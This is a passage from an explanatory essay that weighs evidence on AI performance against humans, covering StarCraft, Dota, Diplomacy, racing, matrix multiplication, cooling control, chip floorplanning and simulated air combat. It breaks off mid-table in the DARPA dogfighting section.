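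The program's games against the strongest human players are more direct evidence. It won 189 of 256 games against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and 32 of 50 against shimatetsu, who had reached the same peak rating. The first result leaves little doubt that the program was stronger than its opponent, but the second is much closer, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of 51% on the program's win rate. Both players could study the program, which did not change, so this was a tougher test than a single afternoon's match. However, the program had exact information about every visible cell and could act on every turn without tiring, which may explain some of its advantage in such a fast game.

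### Games that require cooperation

A program that must cooperate with people learns less from playing against copies of itself, because the copies can develop conventions that no person shares. Some tests have left out this kind of cooperation. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* notes that an AI beat world champions at bridge in 2022, but without the bidding, the stage in which partners exchange information about their cards.

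Diplomacy depends on negotiation even more than bridge does. Seven players compete for control of Europe, make private agreements, then reveal their moves at the same time. They need allies to make progress, but nothing obliges them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system. The planner predicted what the other players would do, partly from their messages, and chose moves for Cicero that stayed close to how people play. The language model then wrote messages based on those planned moves.

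Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. It played at the level of a strong human but was not superhuman. Meta described the program as human-level, and Cicero did not face the world's best players in a dedicated match in the league.

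## StarCraft, Dota and simulated car racing, 2018–2026

StarCraft II is a real-time game with hidden information. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players see only what is near their own units, and the screen shows only part of the map at a time.

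Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a typical StarCraft II game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. They count about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, compared with about 250 legal moves in a Go position. The consequences of an early decision about what to build may not appear until the end of the game.

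Hand speed also matters. Professionals issue hundreds of commands per minute, and a player with the weaker army can win a battle by controlling each unit better. A program with perfect aim and no physical limit on its hand speed could therefore win with mediocre strategy, which makes a victory over a person harder to interpret.

### Learning from human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, uses a neural network to choose actions without searching ahead. The network receives a coarse map and a list of units and buildings with their properties, and it keeps a memory of earlier events. It outputs a type of action, the units that will carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before the next observation.

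DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's network to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Irpan (2019) explains in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* why this looked unpromising. A network that imitates experts eventually makes a mistake that experts don't make. That mistake puts it in a situation for which it has no examples, so it makes more. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the game's length.

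Suppose that a network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step. In a game of 1,000 steps, it will spend about 50 steps on average in a hopeless position. In a game of 2,000 steps, the figure is nearly 200, because there are twice as many chances to go wrong and more steps left, on average, after a mistake. In StarCraft, an early version trained only by imitation played at the level of the Gold league, the third-lowest of seven, although Irpan had not expected imitation to work in the game at all. A later version trained the same way ranked above 84% of players.

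AlphaStar then improved by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the result of each game. A network that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it has not learned to use them, so it soon stops building them. To prevent this, DeepMind penalised the network for moving too far from human-like play and sometimes rewarded it for following the opening of a human game. In a smaller experiment, a version trained without human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the easiest built-in opponent. The version that used human data in all these ways reached 1,540. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games, but random exploration is much less likely to find a workable plan in StarCraft.

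### Why AlphaStar needed a league

DeepMind's later *AlphaStar* post (2019) explains that a program trained by self-play may forget how to beat its earlier versions and keep cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. StarCraft is prone to such cycles because each kind of army is strong against some armies and weak against others.

One remedy is to train against all earlier versions, but this wastes many games on opponents that the program already beats. AlphaStar instead met difficult opponents more often:

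probability of playing opponent B ∝ (1 − w)^p

Here w is the program's win rate against B, and p controls how strongly training concentrates on hard opponents. If p is 2 and the program wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games against them.

In a smaller experiment, plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, and a mixture of self-play and this method reached 1,540. These similar ratings did not show how much the plain self-play program had forgotten about beating its earlier versions. Its win rate against whichever earlier version gave it the most trouble averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

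DeepMind also added players whose job was to find weaknesses. The resulting league contained three kinds of agent:

- Main agents, one for each race, tried to beat every player in the league. These were the agents that DeepMind later tested against people.
- Main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their flaws. They did not need to play well against anyone else.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole league.

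DeepMind saved copies of the agents as permanent opponents and periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation network so they would look for new weaknesses. Twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. In the smaller experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues found about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved only main agents.

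A main exploiter is similar to the program that attacked KataGo, except that its opponent keeps learning. Training against it should make the main agents more robust, though the attempts to repair KataGo suggest that it would not remove every weakness.

### The matches with TLO and MaNa

In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar won 5–0 matches against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), ranks MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. TLO normally played Zerg but had to play Protoss, because this version could play only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map.

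The professionals also faced a different agent in each game, so they could not rely on a weakness they had found in an earlier one. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, counts 11 agents across the two matches and a later exhibition game.

During these ten games, AlphaStar could observe every visible unit on the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera to see them. DeepMind then trained a version that also had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live exhibition game in January 2019. He repeatedly threatened its base with a small force carried by a transport, and AlphaStar moved its whole army back and forth in response. Meanwhile, MaNa built an army of Immortals, which are strong against the Stalkers AlphaStar relied on. One reader of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) objected to the headline and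 proposed separate scores of 10–0 without the camera and 0–1 with it.

The camera version had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa, so its loss does not show that the wider view had decided the earlier games. Korzekwa points out that agents with seven days of training lost 94% of their games against those stronger agents. He thinks the camera version most likely lost because of its short training and the difficulty of managing a camera, but he could not rule out that all the agents shared a weakness that MaNa needed several games to find.

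### The dispute over speed and sight

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won by making better decisions. It averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on an observation. It switched its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals. On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, the camera version was almost as strong as the version with the wider view.

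Many players thought the averages were a misleading comparison. People repeat commands and switch between groups of units without changing anything, and keys that repeat a command rapidly inflated TLO's total. AlphaStar could save its actions for a battle and then aim every one precisely. It was limited to 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, or 50 actions, but that limit didn't prevent it from using all 50 within one second. DeepMind later added a note to its announcement acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

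Korzekwa examined recordings of AlphaStar's games against MaNa and of 15 games between professionals. In the second game against AlphaStar, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, compared with AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between his workers and his main building, while AlphaStar peaked in a decisive battle.

Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case of a person making more than about 450 useful actions per minute. He found that AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds in combat on 14 occasions, and over 500 on six. He concluded that its speed advantage was large enough to have substantially affected the match. His measurements depend on his judgement of what counted as combat, and he says he is not an expert on the game, but they are much more relevant than whole-game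 averages.

In an argument reproduced by Boing Boing, one critic suggested that DeepMind set a generous limit because AlphaStar had copied people's habit of clicking needlessly and could not unlearn it. A strict limit would then have left it with too few useful actions. This is plausible, but it is a guess about DeepMind's motives.

AlphaStar also benefited from direct access to game data. It did not have to recognise units from pixels or steer a mouse, so it could not misread a crowded screen or click on the wrong unit. Even its later version received some information that people must infer or remember, such as the time until a visible unit could attack again.

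Speed alone cannot explain AlphaStar's wins. Earlier StarCraft programs executed tens of thousands of actions per minute, yet according to Vinyals and colleagues, none had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player. AlphaStar had learned to manage an economy and choose when to fight, which those programs did poorly. But the December matches cannot show that its strategy was better than a professional's, because it controlled its units better in battle.

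### Grandmaster under tighter limits

For its next test, DeepMind consulted TLO and other professionals about fairer conditions. AlphaStar now had to use a camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, including camera movements. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation and waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations, so it could react late to a surprise. Depending on its race, it averaged 200 to 259 actions per minute, compared with 234 to 317 for people. TLO, who was by then a co-author of the research and so not an independent judge, wrote that its control was excellent but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve.

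In 2019, AlphaStar played under these limits on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part but did not know which opponent was the program.

| Version | Games with each race | Rating | Standing among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 | 3,699 on average | Above 84% |
| After 27 days in the league | 60 | Not listed here | Top 0.5% |
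| After 44 days in the league | 30 | Protoss 6,275; Terran 6,048; Zerg 5,835 | Above 99.8% |

The final version of AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, StarCraft II's highest league, with all three races. The league contains the top 200 players in each region, so reaching it is far easier than beating the world champion. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* places AlphaStar in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 European players, so up to about 135 people could have ranked above it in Europe alone.

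TLO's own rating was about 6,336. The service's formula for a player's chance of winning is approximately:

P(win) = Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) / 568)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% for equal ratings. Against an opponent with TLO's rating, AlphaStar would be expected to win about 46% of games with Protoss, 31% with Terran and 19% with Zerg. Thirty games against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of roughly 130 rating points, so the Protoss version may have been slightly better or worse than TLO.

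At a fan convention that November, AlphaStar won most of a handful of informal games against Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion. Sotala was using unfamiliar equipment, so those games are weak evidence of AlphaStar's strength. AlphaStar was an expert player, but the ladder results do not show that it was superhuman.

The ladder games also gave people little chance to study their opponent. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not measure how easily players could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. Korzekwa describes suspected AlphaStar games in which it blocked its own units with buildings or stuck to a failing plan. MaNa, who admired the final version, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. The Generals.io program of Straka and colleagues later faced a harder test, since strong opponents could play the same version dozens of times.

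Between AlphaStar's 10–0 result and its Grandmaster ranking, DeepMind changed the races, maps, training and opponents as well as the limits on speed and view, so the drop does not show how much speed and the wider view had helped. In DeepMind's controlled experiments, an imitation-only agent beat a strong built-in opponent in 96% of games without the camera limit and 87% with it. Reducing the permitted action rate substantially weakened AlphaStar, but raising it above the chosen limit also weakened it. The researchers suggest that agents allowed more actions spent their training perfecting battles rather than learning varied strategies. The action-rate experiments measured strength against other agents, so they do not show how much quick, precise control helps against a person.

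### OpenAI Five in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls a hero with its own abilities. OpenAI Five used five copies of a neural network, one for each hero. It trained for ten months by self-play, without learning from human games. OpenAI estimated its total experience at about 45,000 years of play, compared with at most 200 years for each AlphaStar agent in the December matches.

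Winning or losing was too rare a signal for games this long, so OpenAI also gave rewards for intermediate achievements such as earning gold and killing enemy heroes. This could have encouraged each hero to pursue its own rewards. OpenAI therefore mixed them with the team's average:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If τ is 0.5 and one hero earns 1 point while the others earn nothing, that hero receives 0.6 and each teammate receives 0.1. OpenAI raised τ during training, so the heroes learned basic skills before learning to put the team first.

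OpenAI Five lost two games to professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Both teams had to choose from 17 heroes, while the full game offered more than 100, so OG could not use much of its knowledge of unusual combinations. Vinyals and colleagues, who worked for a rival company, also rightly noted that OpenAI had simplified some rules, programmed certain behaviour by hand and let its agents see beyond the camera view. The match was also very short, and by the standard used earlier, two straight wins rule out only a true win rate below about 22%.

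OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate in the public games that followed is better evidence of its strength, but it also lost ten games in a row to one team. A team with an even chance in each game would have a 1 in 1,024 probability of winning ten straight, so this team had almost certainly found a strategy it could repeat against a program that was no longer learning. OpenAI Five was superhuman against nearly everyone who played it under the restricted rules, but a few people could reliably beat it, as later happened with KataGo.

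### Gran Turismo Sophy

Racing games require less long-term planning than StarCraft or Dota but demand precise control near the limit of a car's grip. In 2022 Sony AI presented Gran Turismo Sophy, a program trained to drive in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. It learned by reinforcement learning, mainly from a reward for progress along the track, with penalties for leaving the track or hitting walls.

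A program trained only for speed might ram other cars out of its way. Racing etiquette is also hard to write as a formula, because stewards use judgement to decide who caused a collision. Sony's researchers trained Sophy with a reward for overtaking and penalties for collisions. If the penalties were too weak, Sophy drove aggressively, and if they were too strong, it gave way too readily to rivals. The researchers also had to train Sophy against opponents with different driving styles.

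In July 2021, Sophy beat top human drivers in time trials on three tracks, where each car drove alone. A team of four Sophy cars then raced four of the best human drivers and lost by 86 points to 70. Sony's researchers enlarged the network, adjusted the rewards and improved the training opponents. In October, Sophy won the rematch by 104 to 52. The second score is strong evidence that the improved program could race at championship level, but each event had only three races, and the developers had corrected the faults that the first event exposed.

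Sophy received exact information about the track ahead and the cars around it, much as programs in simulated dogfights did about their opponents. It could also react in under 30 milliseconds, several times faster than a person. To test how much this speed mattered, the researchers retrained it on one track with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. All three versions still lapped faster than the best human driver. Quick reactions therefore do not explain its speed when driving alone, although they may have helped more in traffic. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* calls Sophy superhuman and describes how the company later applied similar learning methods to a table-tennis robot.

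### Language models play StarCraft

Some researchers have recently tested whether language models, which were not built for StarCraft, can play it. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) reports that agents based on a small language model, playing Protoss against Zerg, won 85% to 95% of their games against a built-in opponent at the "VeryHard" setting, with 20 games per result. Additional training on the game improved the agents' results.

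*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) reports that an agent with an added memory system won 65% of its games against built-in opponents, compared with 60% for an earlier design. The newer agent used GPT-4o and the earlier one used GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the memory. Each test had 40 games, so the difference is only two wins.

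These scores are far from evidence of professional play, since AlphaStar's imitation network beat the strong built-in "Elite" opponent in about 95% of games before any reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating as the milestone for StarCraft II. But the language models in the 2026 experiments were old when the paper appeared, so their results are a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do.

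## Engineering problems recast as games, 2018–2026

To use the methods that won at Go, an engineer first has to turn a problem into a game. That means defining a state (what the player sees), a set of legal moves and a score. Reinforcement learning, sometimes with tree search, can then look for moves that score well. Researchers have done this for arithmetic, sorting, air conditioning, computer chip layout and plasma control.

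These games have no opponent. The result is a number, such as a count of multiplications or an energy bill, and it means little until someone compares it with a baseline, the result of an earlier design or controller. Lee Sedol could adapt to AlphaGo and won the fourth game, but an existing controller performs only as well as somebody has tuned it. A weak baseline can therefore make an ordinary method look like a breakthrough, and outsiders may not find out unless they can repeat the test.

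### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example whenever they run a neural network. Take two 2×2 matrices with entries a1 to a4 and b1 to b4, numbered row by row. The schoolbook method needs eight multiplications, two for each entry of the result:

- c1 = a1b1 + a2b3
- c2 = a1b2 + a2b4
- c3 = a3b1 + a4b3
- c4 = a3b2 + a4b4

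In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

| Strassen's products | Entries of the result |
|---|---|
| m1 = (a1 + a4)(b1 + b4) | c1 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7 |
| m2 = (a3 + a4)b1 | c2 = m3 + m5 |
| m3 = a1(b2 − b4) | c3 = m2 + m4 |
| m4 = a4(b3 − b1) | c4 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6 |
| m5 = (a1 + a2)b4 | |
| m6 = (a3 − a1)(b1 + b2) | |
| m7 = (a2 − a4)(b3 + b4) | |

Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it doesn't help with single numbers. But the entries can themselves be large matrices, which take much longer to multiply than to add. A computer can split a big matrix into four blocks, apply the method to the blocks, and then split each block the same way. The number of multiplications for N×N matrices then grows roughly as N^2.81 instead of N³. For 4×4 matrices, two rounds take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the schoolbook method's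 64.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications into a one-player game for a DeepMind program called AlphaTensor. For 2×2 matrices, the state is a table of 64 cells, one for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry in the result. A cell starts at 1 if the product of the first two entries belongs in the third, and at 0 otherwise, so eight cells contain a 1. On each move, the player chooses one multiplication and the result entries it will count towards, then subtracts its contribution from the table. The player tries to reduce every cell to zero, losing one point per move and further points for what remains if the moves run out.

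The schoolbook method clears one cell per move and finishes in eight moves. Strassen's m3 counts towards both c2 and c4. It clears the cell for a1b2 in c2, but it also puts non-zero numbers into three empty cells, because a1b4 does not belong in c2 and neither product belongs in c4. This raises the number of non-zero cells from eight to ten. Later moves cancel the extra entries, and the game ends after seven moves. A player who judged progress by counting non-zero cells would reject m3, so AlphaTensor learned a value function that predicts how many moves are still needed.

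AlphaTensor used a version of AlphaZero's search. Most of the interesting sizes allow more than 10¹² moves at each step, too many to list, so the network proposed a sample of moves for the search to examine. Because these tables are hard to take apart but easy to build, Fawzi and colleagues also combined random moves into tables with known solutions, and trained the network on those as well as on its own games.

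### Records that lasted days or decades

Each finished game gives a correct algorithm that anyone can check by expanding the products, so AlphaTensor's results require much less trust in the developer than a match score does. A single trained agent handled all sizes up to 5×5 and rediscovered Strassen's method. It found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 multiplications, when the previous record was 80. Its 47-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. With ordinary numbers, it found more than 14,000 different 4×4 algorithms that use 49 multiplications, the same number as Strassen's, but none that use fewer.

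Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program, and *Communications of the ACM* described the results as more theoretical than practical. But in a separate test, Fawzi and colleagues included the measured running time on particular chips in the score, and found methods that ran faster than human-designed ones on the same hardware. The search required a lot of computing power. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) points out that AlphaTensor trained for a week on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and that its developers did not report how long the trained program then had to run. Sun and Li (2024) reported in *OpenTensor* that their independent reproduction of the method also found efficient algorithms.

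Days after the AlphaTensor paper appeared, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved on one of its records, reducing the number of multiplications used to multiply 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 to 95.

In 2023 Google DeepMind recast the sorting of short lists as a game. The state was a partly written program and the contents of the computer's memory, and each move added one low-level instruction. Points were awarded for correct sorting and for short or fast programs. The system, AlphaDev, found a program that sorts three items with 17 instructions instead of 18, and one that sorts five items with 42 instead of 46. Specialists had already optimized the existing code, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted AlphaDev's versions.

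AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, still relies on an automatic score but does not recast the problem as a game. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. A language model proposes changes to the code, the evaluator runs and ranks the new versions, and the best correct ones are stored in a database for use in the next round. Its developers, Novikov and colleagues, reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that it matched the lowest known number of multiplications needed to multiply matrices for 38 of 54 sizes and lowered it for 14. For 4×4 matrices it needed 48, one fewer than Strassen's method, though its algorithm used complex numbers even when the matrices did not.

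By June 2025, mathematicians had removed the need for complex numbers, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Saving one multiplication in 49 compounds when the algorithm is applied repeatedly. Six rounds, enough to break a 4,096×4,096 matrix down to single numbers, would save about 12% of the multiplications. The other operations can easily cancel this gain. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 204 other operations and does not claim that it runs faster.

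AlphaEvolve has also contributed to the more theoretical question of how slowly the work of multiplying two N×N matrices can grow as N becomes very large. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers had it rewrite a program that searches for a tighter upper bound on this growth. They then recomputed the result in exact fractions so that rounding errors could not produce a false record.

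### Cooling two real sites

Results in cooling depend on the weather, the building and the previous controller, so they provide no such proof. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a system called BCOOLER at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The state consisted of 50 measurements, such as temperatures and water flow. Every five minutes BCOOLER chose 12 settings, including which machines to run, and its score was the negative of the energy used.

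The researchers had no accurate simulator, so BCOOLER had to learn from the equipment itself, which produced only about 300 examples a day. Before each move, it considered about 100,000 combinations of settings. It discarded any that broke the operators' rules or that its networks predicted would cause trouble later, then usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Several networks made each prediction. When their predictions differed, BCOOLER treated the option as risky and usually avoided it, but it occasionally tried one to learn from the result.

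BCOOLER was tested against a rule-based controller from Trane Technologies, which supplied the building management systems. The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and about 13% less at the other, and it kept to the operators' limits about as well as Trane's controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the 13% saving for the commercial complex. It treats the tests as good evidence from two sites, but not as proof of a lasting, widespread benefit.

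Trane's rules were a fairly demanding baseline because engineers had tuned them before the test, so the savings at an average plant might be larger. But the developers fixed software and adjusted constraints during the test. BCOOLER also saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, so the savings might have been smaller over a full summer.

Learned controllers beat rule-based ones more easily than they beat the best conventional engineering, such as model-predictive control, in which software plans ahead using a physical model of the plant built by engineers. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) reports that a learned controller cut energy costs by 8% against its baseline, which was only comparable to what other studies had achieved with model-predictive control. However, the learned controller needed much less computation while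 running. Luo and colleagues argue that their method also spares engineers from building and maintaining a detailed model of every site.

Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, reported the largest percentage improvement, 22%, but their test was the least demanding. It used a simulated data centre, and the comparison was with the controller that came with the simulator.

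### The dispute over chip floorplanning

A chip contains large blocks called macros, many of them memory, and up to millions of small logic cells. Floorplanning means choosing where the macros go, which affects the chip's speed, power use and wiring. In June 2021 researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning method, later named AlphaChip, could produce a floorplan in under six hours. They called its layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

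In this game, the state is a partly filled grid and each move places one macro. The score comes at the end, after a simpler program has positioned the small cells:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

All three terms are rough estimates on a common scale, and lower is better. The final wiring, power and timing take hours to compute, so AlphaChip learned from these faster estimates instead.

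Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested AlphaChip on public designs in 2023 and found that it did not outperform established methods. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), replying for the developers in *That Chip Has Sailed*, objected that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip first practises on other chips. They compared this to testing an AlphaGo that had never seen Go. They also said that the group had used too little computing power, stopped training too early and chosen outdated chip technology.

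The San Diego group repeated the study to address these serious objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; journal version late 2025) used the pre-trained network that Google had released in 2024. The group doubled the recommended training and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. They also strengthened the main competing method, simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s. It makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that improve it and, early on, accepts some that worsen it to avoid getting stuck. The group's new version of annealing ran 80 searches at once and periodically replaced the weaker ones with copies of the best.

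The results for BlackParrot, a processor design with 220 macros, in 7-nanometre technology were:

| Method | Wire length | Total timing shortfall | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 6.7 m | 590 ns | 12 minutes |
| Cadence's commercial program | 6.1 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes |
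| Human experts | 6.5 m | 357 ns | Under 12 hours |

AlphaChip did better on the smallest design, Ariane, in the same technology, where it used 14% less wire than the human experts, though its timing was worse. In nine tests, AlphaChip had better timing than annealing in six, but annealing produced shorter wiring in seven. On the larger designs, the human experts did better overall in five of six tests. AlphaChip was also far more expensive to run. Cheng and colleagues put its computing cost for an older-technology version of BlackParrot at about 24 times that of annealing.

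Part of the problem was that the cost AlphaChip was trained to minimize did not reliably predict a layout's final measurements. On BlackParrot, AlphaChip's layout had a lower cost than the human layout (0.908 versus 1.186) but needed 36% more wire. Cheng and colleagues also ranked 30 good layouts of Ariane by this cost and by the final measurements. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length and 0.09 for total timing.

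Goldie and colleagues have their own evidence from a blind test inside Google in 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks from the company's TPU chips without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip came first most often, ahead of human experts. It beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1, with the rest tied. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of chips, including 25 blocks of Trillium. The company is unlikely to put poor layouts into such valuable products, so this is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful. But it does not show that a well-tuned rival would have done worse, and outsiders cannot repeat the blind test because the blocks are secret.

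Markov (2023), a chip-design specialist, alleged errors in the conduct, analysis and reporting of the original research. Goldie and colleagues reject the allegations and object that he co-wrote one of the studies he relied on. They report that *Nature* investigated and found in their favour. The journal published an addendum in 2024 but did not retract the paper. The San Diego group also has a stake in the dispute, since Kahng helped create RePlAce, but it has published its test designs, scripts and results.

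AlphaChip may work better on Google's own chips than on public designs. The 20 blocks used for its pre-training are not public, and Cheng and colleagues could not always get their own pre-training to work. One run could succeed and another fail with identical settings on the same machine. As of November 2025, they knew of no published outside reproduction of the 2021 claims. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that nobody could call the claims wrong, but that Google could have published results on public designs.

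On the public evidence, AlphaChip is not superhuman at floorplanning. Researchers who favour learned methods still treat expert quality as a goal. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) proposes using reinforcement learning to adjust an existing layout instead of starting from an empty grid. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the score from experts' layouts.

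## Air combat in simulators and in real aircraft, 2019–2026

A dogfight is a close-range fight between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. Unlike a cooling plant or a chip, an aircraft in a dogfight has an opponent that reacts. Each pilot tries to get behind the other, because a fighter's gun points forwards and an aircraft directly ahead cannot shoot back. A pilot who approaches too fast ends up in front of the target. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes the dogfight as a three-dimensional geometry problem, limited by what the aircraft and the pilots can physically do.

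According to the same survey, combat beyond visual range first occurred on a large scale in the Vietnam War. As weapons and sensors improved, it gradually replaced the dogfight as the main form of air combat. DARPA, the US military's research agency, still chose the dogfight for its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which aims to build pilots' trust in software that flies in combat. Tim Grayson, a DARPA director, gave one reason in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. He said dogfighting was a closed-world problem, which an algorithm can learn well, while machines were still a long way from making strategic decisions in battle.

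The other reason was the danger. Until then, the military had used automation in flight for predictable jobs, such as pulling a jet up before it hits the ground. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Defense News that dogfighting is one of the hardest skills a military pilot must master (*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024). If pilots came to trust a machine in a dogfight, they might let it fly while they managed the wider battle.

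### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition held in simulation from September 2019 to August 2020. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory organised the trials and describes them in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). Eight teams, including the defence company Lockheed Martin and several small firms, each built an agent to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly, and ran much faster than real time. The laboratory also supplied practice opponents. The simplest, called Zombie, flew straight and level, and the most advanced had learned by self-play.

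At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled just to fly the aircraft. By the second trial, two months later, they were making moves that pilots recognised as basic fighter manoeuvres.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, describe the scoring. Neither side fired a gun. Instead, a narrow cone extended from each aircraft's nose, and an opponent inside it at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet lost health at this rate:

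damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

Here d is the distance in feet. The damage is 1 per second at 500 feet but only 0.2 at 2,500 feet, which rewarded getting close. A fight ended when one aircraft had no health left or dropped below 1,000 feet, and it was a draw if neither happened within five minutes.

Pope and colleagues give the cone an aperture of two degrees. Aviation Week calls it a 1-degree cone, which probably means one degree to either side of the nose. If so, the cone was about 105 feet across at its far end and 17 feet across at 500 feet. Winning therefore depended heavily on keeping a fast-moving aircraft's nose steady to within a degree.

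### How the agents learned to fight

The winner was Falco, an agent from Heron Systems, a small American company. Heron trained it by reinforcement learning against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. DeepMind had used a similar league to train its StarCraft program. Training Falco took about five weeks and at least four billion examples, which Aviation Week equates to 30 years of experience in the F-16. Unlike a program that uses tree search, Falco did not predict what either aircraft would do next.

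Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, thought that smooth control won Falco many of its fights. Falco adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while many competitors seemed to do so 50 times a second. When Falco and a rival flew straight at each other, both did damage, but Falco stayed on target and kept scoring during the fractions of a second when the rival's nose drifted off.

Lockheed Martin's agent came second. It had three separate policies for flying and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. Because an agent that starts with random movements almost never gets an opponent inside the cone, the developers also rewarded it for reaching good positions. They designed one policy, with advice from fighter pilots, to settle behind the opponent. Part of its reward was:

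reward = (t − 2) × S − t + 1

The number t is 0 when the agent's nose points at the opponent and 1 when it points directly away. S is close to 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and close to 1 when it is in front.

| Position | t | S | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
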